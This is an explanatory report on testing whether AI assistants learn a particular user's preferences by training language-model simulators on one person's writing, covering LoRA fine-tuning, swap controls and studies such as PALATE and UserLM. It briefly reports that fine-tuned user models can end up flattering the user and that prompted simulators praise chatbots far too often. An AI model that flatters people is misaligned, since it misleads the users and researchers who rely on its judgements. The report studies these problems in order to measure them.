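# Using fine-tuned simulations of specific people to test whether assistants learn user preferences

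## What a simulated person is and what the test is meant to show

Personalizing an AI assistant means changing its behavior to suit a particular user. Assistants built on large language models (programs that write by predicting the next piece of text) now offer this as an ordinary feature. Testing whether it works is hard because only the user can say whether the assistant has learned what they want. One proposed workaround is to train a second language model on a particular person's writing, let it talk to the assistant in that person's place, and measure what the assistant learns.

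Ruth, a hypothetical housing lawyer, has used an assistant for a month. In the first week she had to tell it to drop the introductions, cite the statute before explaining it, and stop advising her to consult a lawyer. Now she rarely corrects it, and she thinks the replies are better. This could be because the assistant has learned her preferences, the company has since released a better model, the assistant has picked up habits that nearly everyone likes, or Ruth has learned how to ask for what she wants.

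If the assistant has learned Ruth's preferences in particular, her version should suit her better than one that a colleague with different tastes used for the month. If it has only improved in general, either version should suit both of them about equally well. The gap can be small. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), real users compared models, and one tuned to each person's own ratings barely beat one tuned to everybody's pooled ratings.

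### Where an assistant keeps what it learns

The simplest place to store what an assistant learns about a user is the prompt, the text that the model reads before it replies. A line such as "Ruth is a housing lawyer, put the statute first" is added before every request. The model itself doesn't change, so deleting the line removes what was learned. Deployed systems typically personalize in this way, according to Kirk and colleagues.

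A memory is a store outside the model that holds notes or past conversations. When Ruth asks something, a search program picks out the entries that look relevant and copies them into the prompt. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have some kind of persistent memory. Memory can fail because the search misses the right note or because it finds one the user would rather leave out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a user who once wanted explanations tailored to their profession but now wants a general overview. In that paper's experiment, people did not consistently prefer replies that used their own memories to replies that didn't.

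Finally, an assistant can keep what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets inside the model. Further training on Ruth's ratings or conversations changes those numbers without leaving a readable record of what was learned. Some methods fall between this and prompting. The personalized model in *PRISM-X* puts a short sequence of learned numbers for each user in front of the prompt, where a written description would otherwise go, but its training also adjusts weights that all users share. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) divides the field slightly differently, into methods that work on the input, the model, and the training objective.

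When testing an assistant, it helps to look only at its replies. A note in its memory reading "prefers brevity" shows that the assistant recorded something, but Ruth may still not be getting answers she prefers.

### What counts as a preference

Ruth says she wants short answers. When she is shown two replies side by side, she often picks the longer one. Three weeks later, after relying on one of those replies at a hearing, she wishes she had picked the other. Her statement, her choice and her later judgment are three different measures of her preferences, and an assistant could do well on one and badly on the others.

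Stated preferences are the easiest to collect. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls preferences explicit when the user specifies them directly and implicit when the system has to infer them from behaviour or context. Explicit preferences can mislead because people have limited insight into what drives their own reactions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with how they rated replies. Features the survey had never asked about, such as length and formatting, tracked the ratings at least as well as text measures of the qualities it had asked about. Stated priorities were still informative, since they lined up with which models other participants perceived as strong on a quality. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named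 urgency as their main reason for wanting help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with.

Choices seem to be the better evidence of what people prefer. Ellis and Huang (2026) found in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that an AI given people's past choices predicted their new ones slightly better than an AI given their written instructions. Their subjects were choosing between lotteries, so the result may not hold for a choice between two explanations of an eviction notice.

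Later endorsement means that the person still supports the outcome after time has passed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as how much a person supports the whole course of an interaction, judged by the preferences they hold at its end. Researchers have tried to measure something similar by asking people twice. In the human study in *RLHS* (2025), shoppers rated an assistant's advice, then learned what only hindsight would tell them, and then decided whether to keep or return the product. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension that collects a rating after a conversation and another after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. The study had only eight participants, so its results are exploratory, but most revisions to trust were downward.

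Ruth's endorsement poses its own problem because, after a month, the assistant may have helped shape the perspective from which she judges it.

Ruth's messages contain plenty of statements and a fair number of reactions, but probably very little about what she thought three weeks later. A test that uses a model trained on them will therefore mostly measure approval in the moment, unless the researchers also collect her later judgements.

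### Why not simply ask the real person

Testing assistants with real people is expensive. The *PRISM-X* experiment brought back 530 people for an average of 52 minutes each at £12 an hour, or about £5,500 in participants' pay, for short conversations with four models. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, add that user studies are slow and difficult to reproduce because people tire and learn as they go. In the original PRISM study, the researchers told the models to keep replies under 50 words, partly to limit participants' fatigue. Each additional system tested adds to the burden. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, ran 320 conversations per simulated user to cover 16 systems, and cite cost as the reason they had no matching human ranking.

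A bigger budget would solve some of these problems, but Ruth still couldn't start her month again. Suppose the company wants to know whether a rival assistant would have learned her preferences faster. By now she has practice at phrasing requests, her cases have moved on, and she has opinions about what assistants can do. If she spends the next month with the rival, it gets a more practiced user than the first assistant did. Researchers can randomize the order across hundreds of users, which gives a fair average but doesn't show which assistant would have learned Ruth's preferences faster. They can also have people talk to several assistants at once, as the *PRISM-X* participants did, but this is only practical for short sessions. Balog and Zhai point out that live experiments on a product's users also cannot show what would have happened under a different system. Such experiments also expose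 real users to whichever version turns out to be worse.

A simulator has no such history. Researchers can copy it, start each copy from the same point with a different assistant, and repeat the test twenty times to see how much of the result was due to chance.

Real people are also inconsistent judges. Ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study returned after three days to judge the same pairs of replies, and favoured the same reply in 68% of the repeats. This self-consistency rate serves as an approximate ceiling for a simulator, since it makes little sense to demand that a simulated Ruth agree with Ruth much more often than Ruth agrees with herself. A simulator can still exceed it. If Ruth picks her settled favourite 80% of the time and the other reply 20% of the time, two of her own answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a simulator that always picked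 her settled favourite would match her 80% of the time.

### Ways to stand in for a user

In this report, a simulator is a language model that plays the user's side of a conversation with an assistant. For Balog and Zhai, the goal of user simulation is an agent that can reproduce every action a specific user might take on a specific task with a specific system. Existing methods differ mainly in how much information about the user they use.

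The easiest way to simulate a person is with a persona prompt, a written description that tells an otherwise unchanged model whom to play. The description can be very short or, as it could be for Ruth, several pages long. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares models told to play "a human user" with models told to play someone relevant to the scenario, such as an adult with a new diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. The method's weakness is that developers have usually trained the underlying model to be a helpful assistant. Real users type as little as they can, leave things out, reveal what they want bit by bit and then leave. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistant models playing users are too cooperative and too tidy, and reports that better assistants make worse simulated users.

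A digital twin is a model meant to answer as one real person would, based on data about that person. Researchers typically interview the person or give them a long questionnaire, supply the answers to a model, and then ask it new questions. Some authors use the term more loosely for any imitation of a named individual, including imitations of their writing style. A twin built from a survey may contain a lot of information about the person's opinions but none about how they react to a bad reply from an assistant.

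A population-wide user model instead learns how users behave in general. Naous and colleagues trained theirs on about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Ordinary assistant training teaches a model to write the assistant's replies, but this model learned to write the human's messages, given a rough statement of the human's goal, and to end the conversation where the human had ended it. The resulting model writes much more like a user, but it has learned nothing about Ruth in particular.

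Per-person fine-tuning applies the same reversal to one person. Training on Ruth's own messages changes the model's weights so that it imitates her.

### How fine-tuning and LoRA work

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen body of text. To make a simulator of Ruth, researchers take her real conversations and cut each one off just before a message of hers. The model reads the conversation so far, *h*, and assigns a probability to the message that she actually wrote, *u*. Training then adjusts the weights so that this message becomes a little more likely, and repeats the step across all her messages. In symbols, it minimizes

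loss = −Σ log P(*u* | *h*)

where the sum runs over her messages. The researchers keep some of her conversations out of training altogether and use these held-out data only for checking, because a model can do well on text it has already seen by memorizing it.

Adjusting every weight is expensive. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024), in *Panza*, a project that fine-tuned models on individuals' emails, put the requirement at more than 60 gigabytes of graphics memory for a model with seven billion weights, well beyond a home computer. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers. A table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million of them. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and only 8 columns, and *A* has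 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training touches only *A* and *B*, which is 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the table. (The 8 is a setting that the researcher picks.)

The assumption is that a general model needs only a small adjustment to imitate Ruth. If so, one large model can serve everybody, with a small separate file for each person. The adjustment can also require little data. Nicolicioiu and colleagues report that fewer than 100 emails were enough to imitate someone's writing style convincingly.

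### Sounding like Ruth, answering like Ruth, judging like Ruth

Matching a person's writing style is only one of the things people mean by an accurate simulation. A simulator may sound like Ruth, with her lower-case openings and habit of quitting mid-topic. This is usually called behavioural fidelity, which is how closely the simulator's messages resemble the person's.

Predicting Ruth's answers is a separate ability from imitating her writing. A model might correctly predict her opinion on rent control but express it in prose she would never write. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for imitations of specific people, therefore scores consistency of opinion separately from vocabulary, tone and sentence structure. Good scores on answers can also mislead, because most people are close to average on most questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that low average error alone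 is not evidence that a model has captured the individual.

Another ability is judging an assistant as Ruth would, which means preferring the reply she would prefer when two assistants answer her question. Preference agreement measures this as the share of cases in which the simulator picks the same option as the person.

A simulator can imitate Ruth's messages well without capturing her judgement of the assistant's replies. Suppose she types "ok thanks" both when a reply has solved her problem and when she has given up on the assistant and is about to ring a colleague. A simulator trained on her messages could reproduce both perfectly and contain no information about which replies were good. Training rewards the model for making her words likely, so her satisfaction affects the model only as far as it shows in those words. Zhu and colleagues therefore build a separate judge for each person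 alongside the simulator. The judge is a model or rubric that scores the assistant's replies, based on that person's own satisfaction ratings.

The simulator must be able to judge replies as Ruth would, because the test is meant to show whether the assistant, after its month, gives replies that she would prefer. A simulator could pass every check on its style and still get this judgment wrong. It still needs to sound like her, though, because the assistant learns from what it writes. If the simulated Ruth never complains about being told to consult a lawyer, the assistant has no way to learn that she dislikes it.

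The simulator does not have to be perfect. Balog and Zhai draw a comparison with search engine evaluation, where researchers have long relied on incomplete relevance judgements and found that the gaps have little effect on how systems rank. By that standard, a simulated Ruth can get Ruth's typos and some of her choices wrong, as long as it ranks the assistants as Ruth would, including where her ranking differs from the average user's.

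## Proposals and the full design of the test

Most ideas for such a test come from essays and forum posts by people who usually wanted a model of a person for some other purpose. Researchers have since built several of the parts, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that combines them all. Zhu and colleagues come closest. They use a LoRA simulator for each person that chats freely with the chatbots being tested, but they have no human ranking.

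### An interviewer that learns which questions to ask

In *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, looks for a way to learn about someone from a short interview, because most people haven't written enough for a model to imitate them. Standard personality tests waste questions because they ask everyone the same things regardless of their earlier answers. A chatbot told to conduct the interview might just copy a stereotypical psychoanalyst. Branwen therefore proposes training a model to interview people.

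1. Gather old survey data in which every answer carries the respondent's ID number, so that each record is a triplet of question, answer and ID. A few people who took every test are more useful than thousands who took one each.
2. Train a language model on the triplets. It learns to predict how each respondent answers, and also to estimate which respondent a set of answers came from.
3. Pick a respondent, say number 412, and look through the questions they answered for the one that most raises the probability of the right ID.
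4. Add that question and its answer to the interview, search the remaining questions in the same way, and stop when the ID has become easy to guess. Do this for every respondent, several times each, with different subsets of the questions.
5. Train the model again on the resulting sequences, as examples of good interviews. It can now question strangers. Its guess at a stranger's ID means nothing, but another model can use the transcript.

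If *h* is the interview so far, the value of asking question *q* and hearing answer *a* in step 3 is

gain = log P(ID | *h*, *q*, *a*) − log P(ID | *h*)

Suppose there are 1,000 respondents and the model knows nothing yet about respondent 412, so the correct ID has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If 900 respondents would answer a question as 412 did, the answer raises this probability only to 1 in 900, a gain of about 0.1 in natural log probability. If 100 would, it rises to 1 in 100, a gain of about 2.3.

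So far the interviewer has only learned to ask questions from the old surveys. To fix this, Branwen proposes creating synthetic respondents. The model generates an interview, researchers attach a new ID to it and retrain, and the model can then answer any question as that imaginary person. He suggests making about 10,000 of them and collecting questions from any source, even every sentence ending in a question mark in a large body of web text. Each synthetic person answers the questions, and the search is repeated. If no question comes up twice, the interviewer has to learn to invent new ones. The synthetic answers can teach it how to interview, but they add no facts about real people.

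The ID is a convenient target but probably not quite the right one. Twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among a million, since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. Branwen estimates elsewhere that personality and moral values take perhaps kilobits to describe, which would mean at least a thousand such answers. The search could therefore identify the ID and stop while the model can still predict very little about the person's tastes. For a test of assistants, it would be better to score each question by how much it improves predictions of the person's other answers.

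The search also chooses its questions after seeing the answers. "Have you ever been to prison?" looks excellent for a respondent who has been to prison, but it wastes time with nearly everyone else. A live interviewer has to choose a question before hearing the answer, so it should weigh all the answers it might get.

### A model trained on everything one person wrote

*Guardian Angels* (2026) is Branwen's proposal for a language model that shares one person's personality, values and preferences and can act on their behalf. He planned to try it first on himself. The prototype, which he calls the Gwern Branwen Transformer, would be an existing model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 1 GB of his text, including his website, his forum comments and more than a million chat messages. He would score it by its loss on writing kept out of training, such as his recent comments.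 Because the loss is an objective number, AI agents could try changes to the training and keep those that lower it.

A model could achieve low loss on Branwen's comments largely by imitating his style. He also describes a check that tests more directly whether the model can predict his opinions. Several versions of the model generate questions for him, he answers them, and each version gets a score for how well it predicted his answers. He then drops the worst version and trains a replacement. His wording still affects the score, but each version has to predict what he will say about something new.

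Branwen doubts that outsiders could ever score such a model. "There is no leaderboard for 'understands what my principal wants'," he writes, where the principal is the person the model serves. He thinks the only meaningful evaluation follows a single user over time, with that user as the judge, using measures such as how often they endorse the model's output and how heavily they edit its drafts. He has founded a company based on the idea, Guardian Angel Intelligence, which would benefit if nobody else could test its product.

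Still, the objection seems right that Ruth, not her simulation, has the final say on whether an assistant suits her. But the simulation can generate a set of choices once, which researchers then reuse for every assistant they test.

Branwen also posted *Guardian Angels* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, where one reader asked whether the model should find better odds for someone addicted to sports betting or help her stop. Researchers testing an assistant face a milder version of this question and must decide beforehand whether to count Ruth's choices in the moment or her later judgments as correct. Another reader, who had tried fine-tuning models to match their own behavior, called the results "always extremely biased" and saw no way to separate matching a user's goals from flattering the user. That is one person's experience, but it is a reason to check a simulator on choices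 where Ruth rejected the more flattering reply.

### Other proposals, and other kinds of data

*Project "MIRI as a Service"*, also on LessWrong, proposes building digital replicas of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar groups to speed up work on AI safety. The project would collect everything a researcher has written, fine-tune the best available model on it, and repeat the process whenever a better model comes out. One commenter suggested judging such replicas by comparing their answers with the researcher's and having the researcher rate how good a substitute the replica is. These two measurements could easily disagree, because a researcher might rate a replica highly for sounding a little cleverer than they do. That bias would not affect a comparison with answers the researcher gave before seeing the replica's.

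People who write little leave other evidence of their preferences, such as what they click on. *Screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user*, a reply to Branwen, proposes recording a person's screen and testing whether a model can predict which of ten posts they click on, or which sections of a paper they read. Its author had recorded about eight hours at the time of writing. Clicks are useful for testing assistants because they are choices, but they are weak evidence about replies because people click on things they turn out to dislike. A recording of which paragraphs Ruth copies from a reply into her own letters would be stronger evidence.

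*Lifelogging for alignment and immortality* proposes a far bigger version that would record 1,000 volunteers for up to five years, cost under $2 million, and train simulators to predict a given person's next actions. Each volunteer would contribute at least 10,000 hours, and the full dataset would contain tens of millions of hours.

The way the data is split matters as much as the amount. *AI that represents you can't be neutral* describes a benchmark that gives a model half of an autobiography and asks it to predict the person's behavior in the other half. A commenter objected that people write autobiographies late in life and all at once, so the early chapters already reflect how things turned out, and said a diary would be better. The author largely agreed, and thought a study with living people would be more interesting anyway.

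Naous and colleagues, who have trained user models themselves, suggest fine-tuning their population-wide model into more personal ones, which they hope would need less data than training from scratch. They mostly have groups in mind, such as non-native speakers of English in a particular region. How much of Ruth's own text it would take to go from a group to one individual is an open question.

### The test, step by step

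With Ruth as the person, the complete test could run like this.

1. Split her data into three parts, to train the simulator, to check it, and to test the assistant. The data include her conversations and her choices, meaning the times she saw two replies and picked one. All conversations about the same legal case should go into the same part, or the simulator could learn in training how a case in the test turned out. Her most recent choices should go into the part for testing the assistant.

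2. Train the simulator on her messages. Naous and colleagues found that a model without assistant training made a better starting point than a finished assistant. If her messages reveal too little about which replies she liked, researchers should also train a separate judge on some of her choices.

3. Check the simulator and its judge on choices held out for this purpose. Researchers should set the pass mark in advance. A sensible one would be that the judge agrees with Ruth clearly more often than a model of the average user does. The simulator's reactions must also give the assistant something to learn from. For *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants remember the way users like to interact, two annotators read a sample of sessions and confirmed that the simulated reactions conveyed the preference.

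4. Freeze the simulator and let it talk to a fresh copy of the assistant over several sessions. Researchers have to decide how much freedom to give it. In *COPE* (2026) the assistant has 51 interactions with each simulated user in chronological order, but the simulator only presents fixed questions and judges the replies against fixed criteria. This keeps it from inventing new preferences along the way. It also keeps it from changing the subject or giving up halfway, as Ruth might.

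5. Test the assistant on choices that Ruth made and that neither model has seen. The assistant reads her question and both replies, and picks the one it expects her to prefer. It gets no feedback, because otherwise the test would become another lesson. *Why Bother Me Again?* takes a similar precaution, with simulated users who stop reacting to the manner of a reply once testing begins.

6. Run the swap control. Another fresh copy of the assistant has the same number of sessions with a simulator of someone else, and then takes the test on Ruth's choices.

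7. Ask Ruth to judge a sample of new replies from both copies, side by side, without knowing which is which. An assistant that can pick the better of two replies may still be unable to write a good one, so her old choices can't settle this. The sample should be random, though she could look at some extra cases where the simulator was least certain. If she judges some pairs again a few days later, researchers also get her self-consistency. Naous and colleagues name law as one of the fields where work with real experts remains necessary.

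### Learning curves

Repeating step 5 after every session, each time on a disposable copy of the assistant, produces a learning curve. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a related kind of curve for assistants that helped 100 simulated users with math, logic and medical questions. Each user had three preset preferences, such as wanting the key points at the end, and worked through 20 sessions on each of five sets of problems. When a reply went against a preference, the simulated user corrected the assistant and made no progress on the problem.

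At every session, Mehri and colleagues compared an assistant that had a memory with the same assistant without one. With Llama-3.3-70B, corrections and conversation length fell fastest over the first five sessions and gradually leveled off in the last ten. Problem-solving improved less steadily, and in some sessions memory hardly helped. Overall, memory reduced the average number of corrections per session from 2.98 to 1.96 and raised the share of problems solved from 41.8% to 46.4%. The trends were similar when nineteen people worked with the assistants for three sessions, although they were enforcing preferences they had adopted for the study.

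The curve probably starts steeply largely because a user with three preferences, who states one outright whenever the assistant violates it, can teach all of them in a few sessions. Ruth has more than three preferences, only hints at some, and wants different things for a court filing and a quick email. Her curve would likely rise more slowly, and a test that stopped after five sessions might miss much of the learning.

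It would help to plot the assistant's agreement with the simulator's judge on the same graph as its agreement with Ruth's own choices. If agreement with the judge keeps rising after agreement with Ruth levels off, the assistant is probably learning the simulator's quirks.

### The swap control

The following numbers are invented. 200 of Ruth's choices remain for the final test, and the other person is Martin, a colleague with different tastes.

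| What was tested on Ruth's choices | Agreement with Ruth |
|---|---|
| The assistant before any sessions | 60% |
| After 20 sessions with simulated Martin | 64% |
| After 20 sessions with simulated Ruth | 71% |
| Ruth herself, asked again | 85% |

The assistant gained 11 points from its sessions with simulated Ruth. It would also have gained 4 of those points from sessions with simulated Martin, perhaps by learning to skip unnecessary introductions. The other 7 points came from learning Ruth's own preferences. Ruth's self-consistency of 85% roughly indicates how much more the assistant could improve, but it isn't a strict limit.

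The answer depends heavily on who Martin is. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) point out that swapping one user's history for another's usually changes the topic as well. They tested this on a language model that sorts news articles into 15 categories using six earlier items from the user's history. Giving it a random user's history instead cut accuracy by 10.1 points, but the right history beat a model trained with no history by only 2.3 points. Most of the 10.1-point gap therefore came from the harm done by the wrong history, not from the benefit of personalization.

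Subject matter explained much of the rest. When Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the category labels from each history, the labels reproduced 86% of the gap. The gap fell to 3.6 points when they replaced the random user's history with a similar user's, and to 0.9 when they used histories assembled from other people's articles to match the original in category and content. In a separate experiment on users who were not in the training data, a person's own history beat a similar user's by 0.65 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

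Sorting news is very different from answering a month of legal questions, and four other tasks from the same benchmark showed hardly any gap. The gap sizes may not carry over to assistants, but the same problem could easily arise. If Martin were a wedding planner, the assistant would answer Ruth's questions with a memory full of venues and florists, and might agree with her only 57% of the time. The swap gap would then be 14 points, more than the assistant's whole improvement.

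A better partner would be another housing lawyer. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a graded series of swaps, from replacing a record with another user's record on similar content to exchanging the whole profile. Researchers could similarly run the control with both a similar person and a random one, and add a copy of the assistant that practiced the same tasks without any user's history. However, a partner can also be too similar. If Martin also wants the statute first, the assistant can learn that from him, and researchers will count it as general improvement even though Ruth cares about it.

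Simulated Ruth might also be the better teacher. If she complains more than simulated Martin, an assistant will learn more from her about what people dislike in general. Testing both copies on both people's choices corrects for this. Suppose the copy trained with Martin's simulator scores 66% on his choices and the copy trained with Ruth's scores 63%. The gap is then 3 points on Martin's choices, compared with 7 on Ruth's. Averaging the two gaps cancels any general advantage of Ruth's simulator, because that advantage widens the gap on her choices and narrows the gap on his by the same amount. The estimate of personal learning drops from 7 points to 5.

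Chance could also explain a gap of this size. On 200 choices, 7 points is a difference of 14. Suppose the two copies disagreed on 50 of the choices, and the copy trained with Ruth's simulator was right on 32 of them. Tossing a fair coin 50 times gives a split at least that uneven about 6% or 7% of the time. Several hundred more choices from Ruth would reduce the uncertainty, but the simulator was meant to spare her that work. To find out whether an assistant learns people's preferences in general, researchers would do better to run the test on dozens of people, each with their own simulator and swap partner, and average the results.

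## Simulators trained on one person's own words

PALATE, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, is the study closest to the design above. It compares role-playing chatbots, which play a fictional character and improvise a story with the user. Role-play differs greatly from housing law, but it suits the method because people want very different things from a story and there is rarely one correct reply.

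### How PALATE works

Five volunteers picked characters from a pool of 300, chatted with one chatbot (DeepSeek V4 Flash), and rated its replies from 1 to 5 as they went. They wrote 5,133 messages, about 1,000 each. Zhu and colleagues held out whole conversations containing roughly a quarter of these messages, and used the rest to train a separate LoRA for each person on top of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each simulator learned to write one person's next message, or to end the conversation where that person had ended it. It received no name, profile or demographic details, so it learned about the person only from their messages.

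Each simulator then talked freely with 16 chatbots, meeting the same ten characters twice on each. Having every chatbot continue a saved transcript would have been simpler, but a side experiment showed that this can skew the comparison. The researchers took five real conversations, kept the user's messages and the plot fixed, and rewrote the character's earlier lines to be better or worse. Four chatbots then continued both versions. Their replies averaged 4.64 out of 5 after the better lines and 4.30 after the worse ones, and the gap ranged from 0.10 for one chatbot to 0.57 for another. A transcript of Ruth talking to somebody else's assistant would probably favor some assistants over others in the same way.

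Each person has a separate scoring rubric. To write it, a language model read 50 of the person's rated exchanges, including what they wrote next, and listed four things that this person in particular rewards, with notes on what their reactions tend to mean. One person's rubric includes concrete progress in the story and characters who take the initiative, while another's includes awkward restraint and warmth that builds slowly. A judge, GPT-5.5, used the rubric and the simulator's next message to predict how the person would have rated each reply. It also scored the chatbots on two rubrics shared by all users, one for single replies and one for whole conversations.

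### The fooling rate

To check the simulators, Zhu and colleagues replayed the held-out conversations and had the simulator write a message wherever the person had written one. A judge model saw the two messages side by side, with other messages by the same person for reference, and had to pick the real one. The fooling rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the simulator's message, so a rate of 0.5 means the judge did no better than chance. In a separate check, a judge saw one message at a time and gave it an identity consistency score from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted the person.

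| Simulator | Underlying model | Fooling rate | Identity consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.002 | 15.0 |
| Prompted | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.180 | 55.9 |
| Prompted, with a written profile | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.242 | 61.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the person | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.561 | 77.6 |

The fine-tuned simulators' advantage in the last two rows can't be credited to fine-tuning alone, because they run on Qwen and the prompted simulators run on DeepSeek. The table has no row for Qwen with a profile or for DeepSeek after training. Training probably explains most of the advantage, since untrained Qwen almost never fooled the judge, but its share can't be measured from this table.

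A rate above 0.5 is also no better than 0.5. For one of the five users, the judge mistook the simulator for the person 68% of the time. The most likely reason is that the simulator wrote more typical messages than the person did. People sometimes write in ways that are unusual for them, and a judge comparing style against samples will favor the message that looks more usual. In a small comparison on two users, updating all the model's weights gave a rate of 0.650 with one judge, compared with 0.467 for a LoRA add-on. Zhu and colleagues kept LoRA, partly for its lower cost and partly because having fewer than 1,000 examples per person makes overfitting (memorizing the examples instead of learning from them) more likely.

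### Different winners, by small margins

No chatbot came first for all five people. The table below shows each person's top-ranked chatbot, its lead over the runner-up on the five-point scale, and how well that person's rubric matched their own ratings.

| User | Highest-scoring chatbot | Lead over runner-up | Rubric's agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-Max | 0.02 | 0.540 |
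| 2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.03 | 0.544 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.02 | 0.712 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.743 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.01 | 0.526 |

Each average comes from 40 scored replies, so leads this small could easily be chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro was first or within 0.07 of first for every user, so by these scores a company that gave everyone that model would do almost as well as one that chose the best model for each user. The same three chatbots came last for all five users.

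Qwen3-Max is better evidence that tastes differ. It came first for user 1 and thirteenth of 16 for user 4, more than half a point behind the leader. The simulated users' average scores were fairly stable. The chatbot rankings from the two runs had a correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean the same order), and rankings from two other judge models had correlations above 0.9 with GPT-5.5's. These correlations show only that the procedure gives consistent results, and judging whether those results are right requires the last column of the table.

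For that column, Zhu and colleagues took pairs of replies from the same held-out conversation that the person had rated differently, and checked whether the rubric's scores put them in the same order. The personal rubrics averaged 0.613 over the five people, where chance is 0.5. The shared rubric for single replies averaged 0.480, or 0.507 when the judge also saw the person's next message. The personal rubrics therefore contain some information about the person, though not much for three of the five people, and the shared rubric did slightly better for user 2.

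A weak judge can still rank chatbots correctly if its mistakes are random, because they average out over many replies. Consistent mistakes remain however many replies the judge scores. For example, a rubric that overrates vivid description will overrate a chatbot that describes everything vividly. The pairs also came from a single chatbot, so they provide little evidence of how well the rubric handles differences between chatbots.

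A bigger worry is that the judge saw the real person's next message when the 0.613 agreement was measured, but in the main test it sees one written by the simulator. With no next message, average agreement fell to 0.551, and for users 1 and 5 it fell to just below chance. If the simulator reacts to good and bad replies as the person would, the agreement may hold up. If it only imitates the person's style, its reactions could add nothing or mislead the judge. An easy test is to replace the real reactions in the held-out conversations with the simulator's and see whether agreement stays near 0.61.

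PALATE has other gaps as a model for testing Ruth's assistant. The simulators learned only how people behave toward DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is one of the 16 chatbots, and some of the ten test characters may have appeared in the training conversations. The simulators' underlying model is another of the 16. It finished thirteenth, so it got no obvious advantage, but such overlap is a general problem for these tests. There is still no ranking by the five people to compare with the simulators' ranking. PALATE also measures satisfaction with role-play as it happens, so it can't show whether a chatbot learned anything about its user between one conversation and the next.

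### Learning the user's side of a conversation

PALATE follows the training method of UserLM, the population-wide user model by Naous and colleagues. A conversation in which the user writes *K* messages becomes *K* + 1 training examples, one for each message and one for the decision to stop. The model also gets a deliberately rough statement of the user's goal. Without it, researchers couldn't steer the model toward a task, but if it contained everything the user was going to say, the model would just repeat it.

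The usual score for such a model is perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts what people really wrote. A perplexity of 7 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or piece of a word) is equivalent to a choice among seven equally likely ones. UserLM scored 7.4 on conversations from the PRISM study, which were not in its training data. The assistant version of Llama, a model of the same size, scored 36.3.

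Prompted assistants also fail to stay in the user's role. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM. Ruth's simulator would need to stay in role too, because a simulated lawyer who starts drafting the letter herself gives the assistant nothing to learn from.

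The choice of simulator changes how good an assistant looks. When GPT-4o helped simulated users with 65 math and coding tasks, it scored 74.6% if another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% if UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. It may be, but they also stopped UserLM from ending conversations and discarded any message over 25 words, which forced it to reveal the task in fragments. It's hard to know which figure is more accurate without a success rate for real people on the same tasks.

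*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* independently compares UserLM with six prompted simulators. The simulators attempted the tasks from about 1,000 real conversations, and the researchers compared how often simulated and real users did things such as complain, change the request or mention their family. UserLM was closest to real users on most measures. On feedback to the chatbot, its distance from real users was 6.7 on a 100-point scale, compared with 25 to 45 for the prompted simulators, which praised the chatbot far too often. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, UserLM wrote 90, and the wordiest prompted simulator wrote 2,102.

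More detailed persona prompts often made simulators less realistic. A simulator given a persona suited to the task disclosed personal information even less realistically than one told to be "a human user". For GPT-5.2, the distance from real users on this measure rose from 58.0 to 91.5. A persona prompt describing Ruth might have the same effect, producing a simulated Ruth who keeps mentioning that she is a housing lawyer.

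UserLM's lead has caveats. Part of the test data came from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that UserLM was trained on. UserLM also used a much narrower vocabulary than real users. It was worse than three of the six prompted simulators at matching the number of turns in real conversations, although the experiment limited every simulated conversation to between four and ten turns.

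### Base model or finished assistant

Developers make an assistant by training a base model to predict ordinary text, then training it further to follow instructions and be helpful. A simulator can start from either the base model or the assistant. Naous and colleagues found advantages to starting from the base model. An AI-text detector rated the base-model version's messages as 80% likely to be human, compared with 57% for the assistant version and 90% for real users. The base-model version was also better at judging when to stop, but the assistant version was slightly better at sticking to the user's goal.

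*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) argues that a base model can continue text in the voice of any of the hundreds of millions of people whose writing it learned from, but that assistant training suppresses much of the variety and ambiguity real users show. Many reported failures of simulated users would then come from asking an assistant to play a user, rather than from a limit of language models in general.

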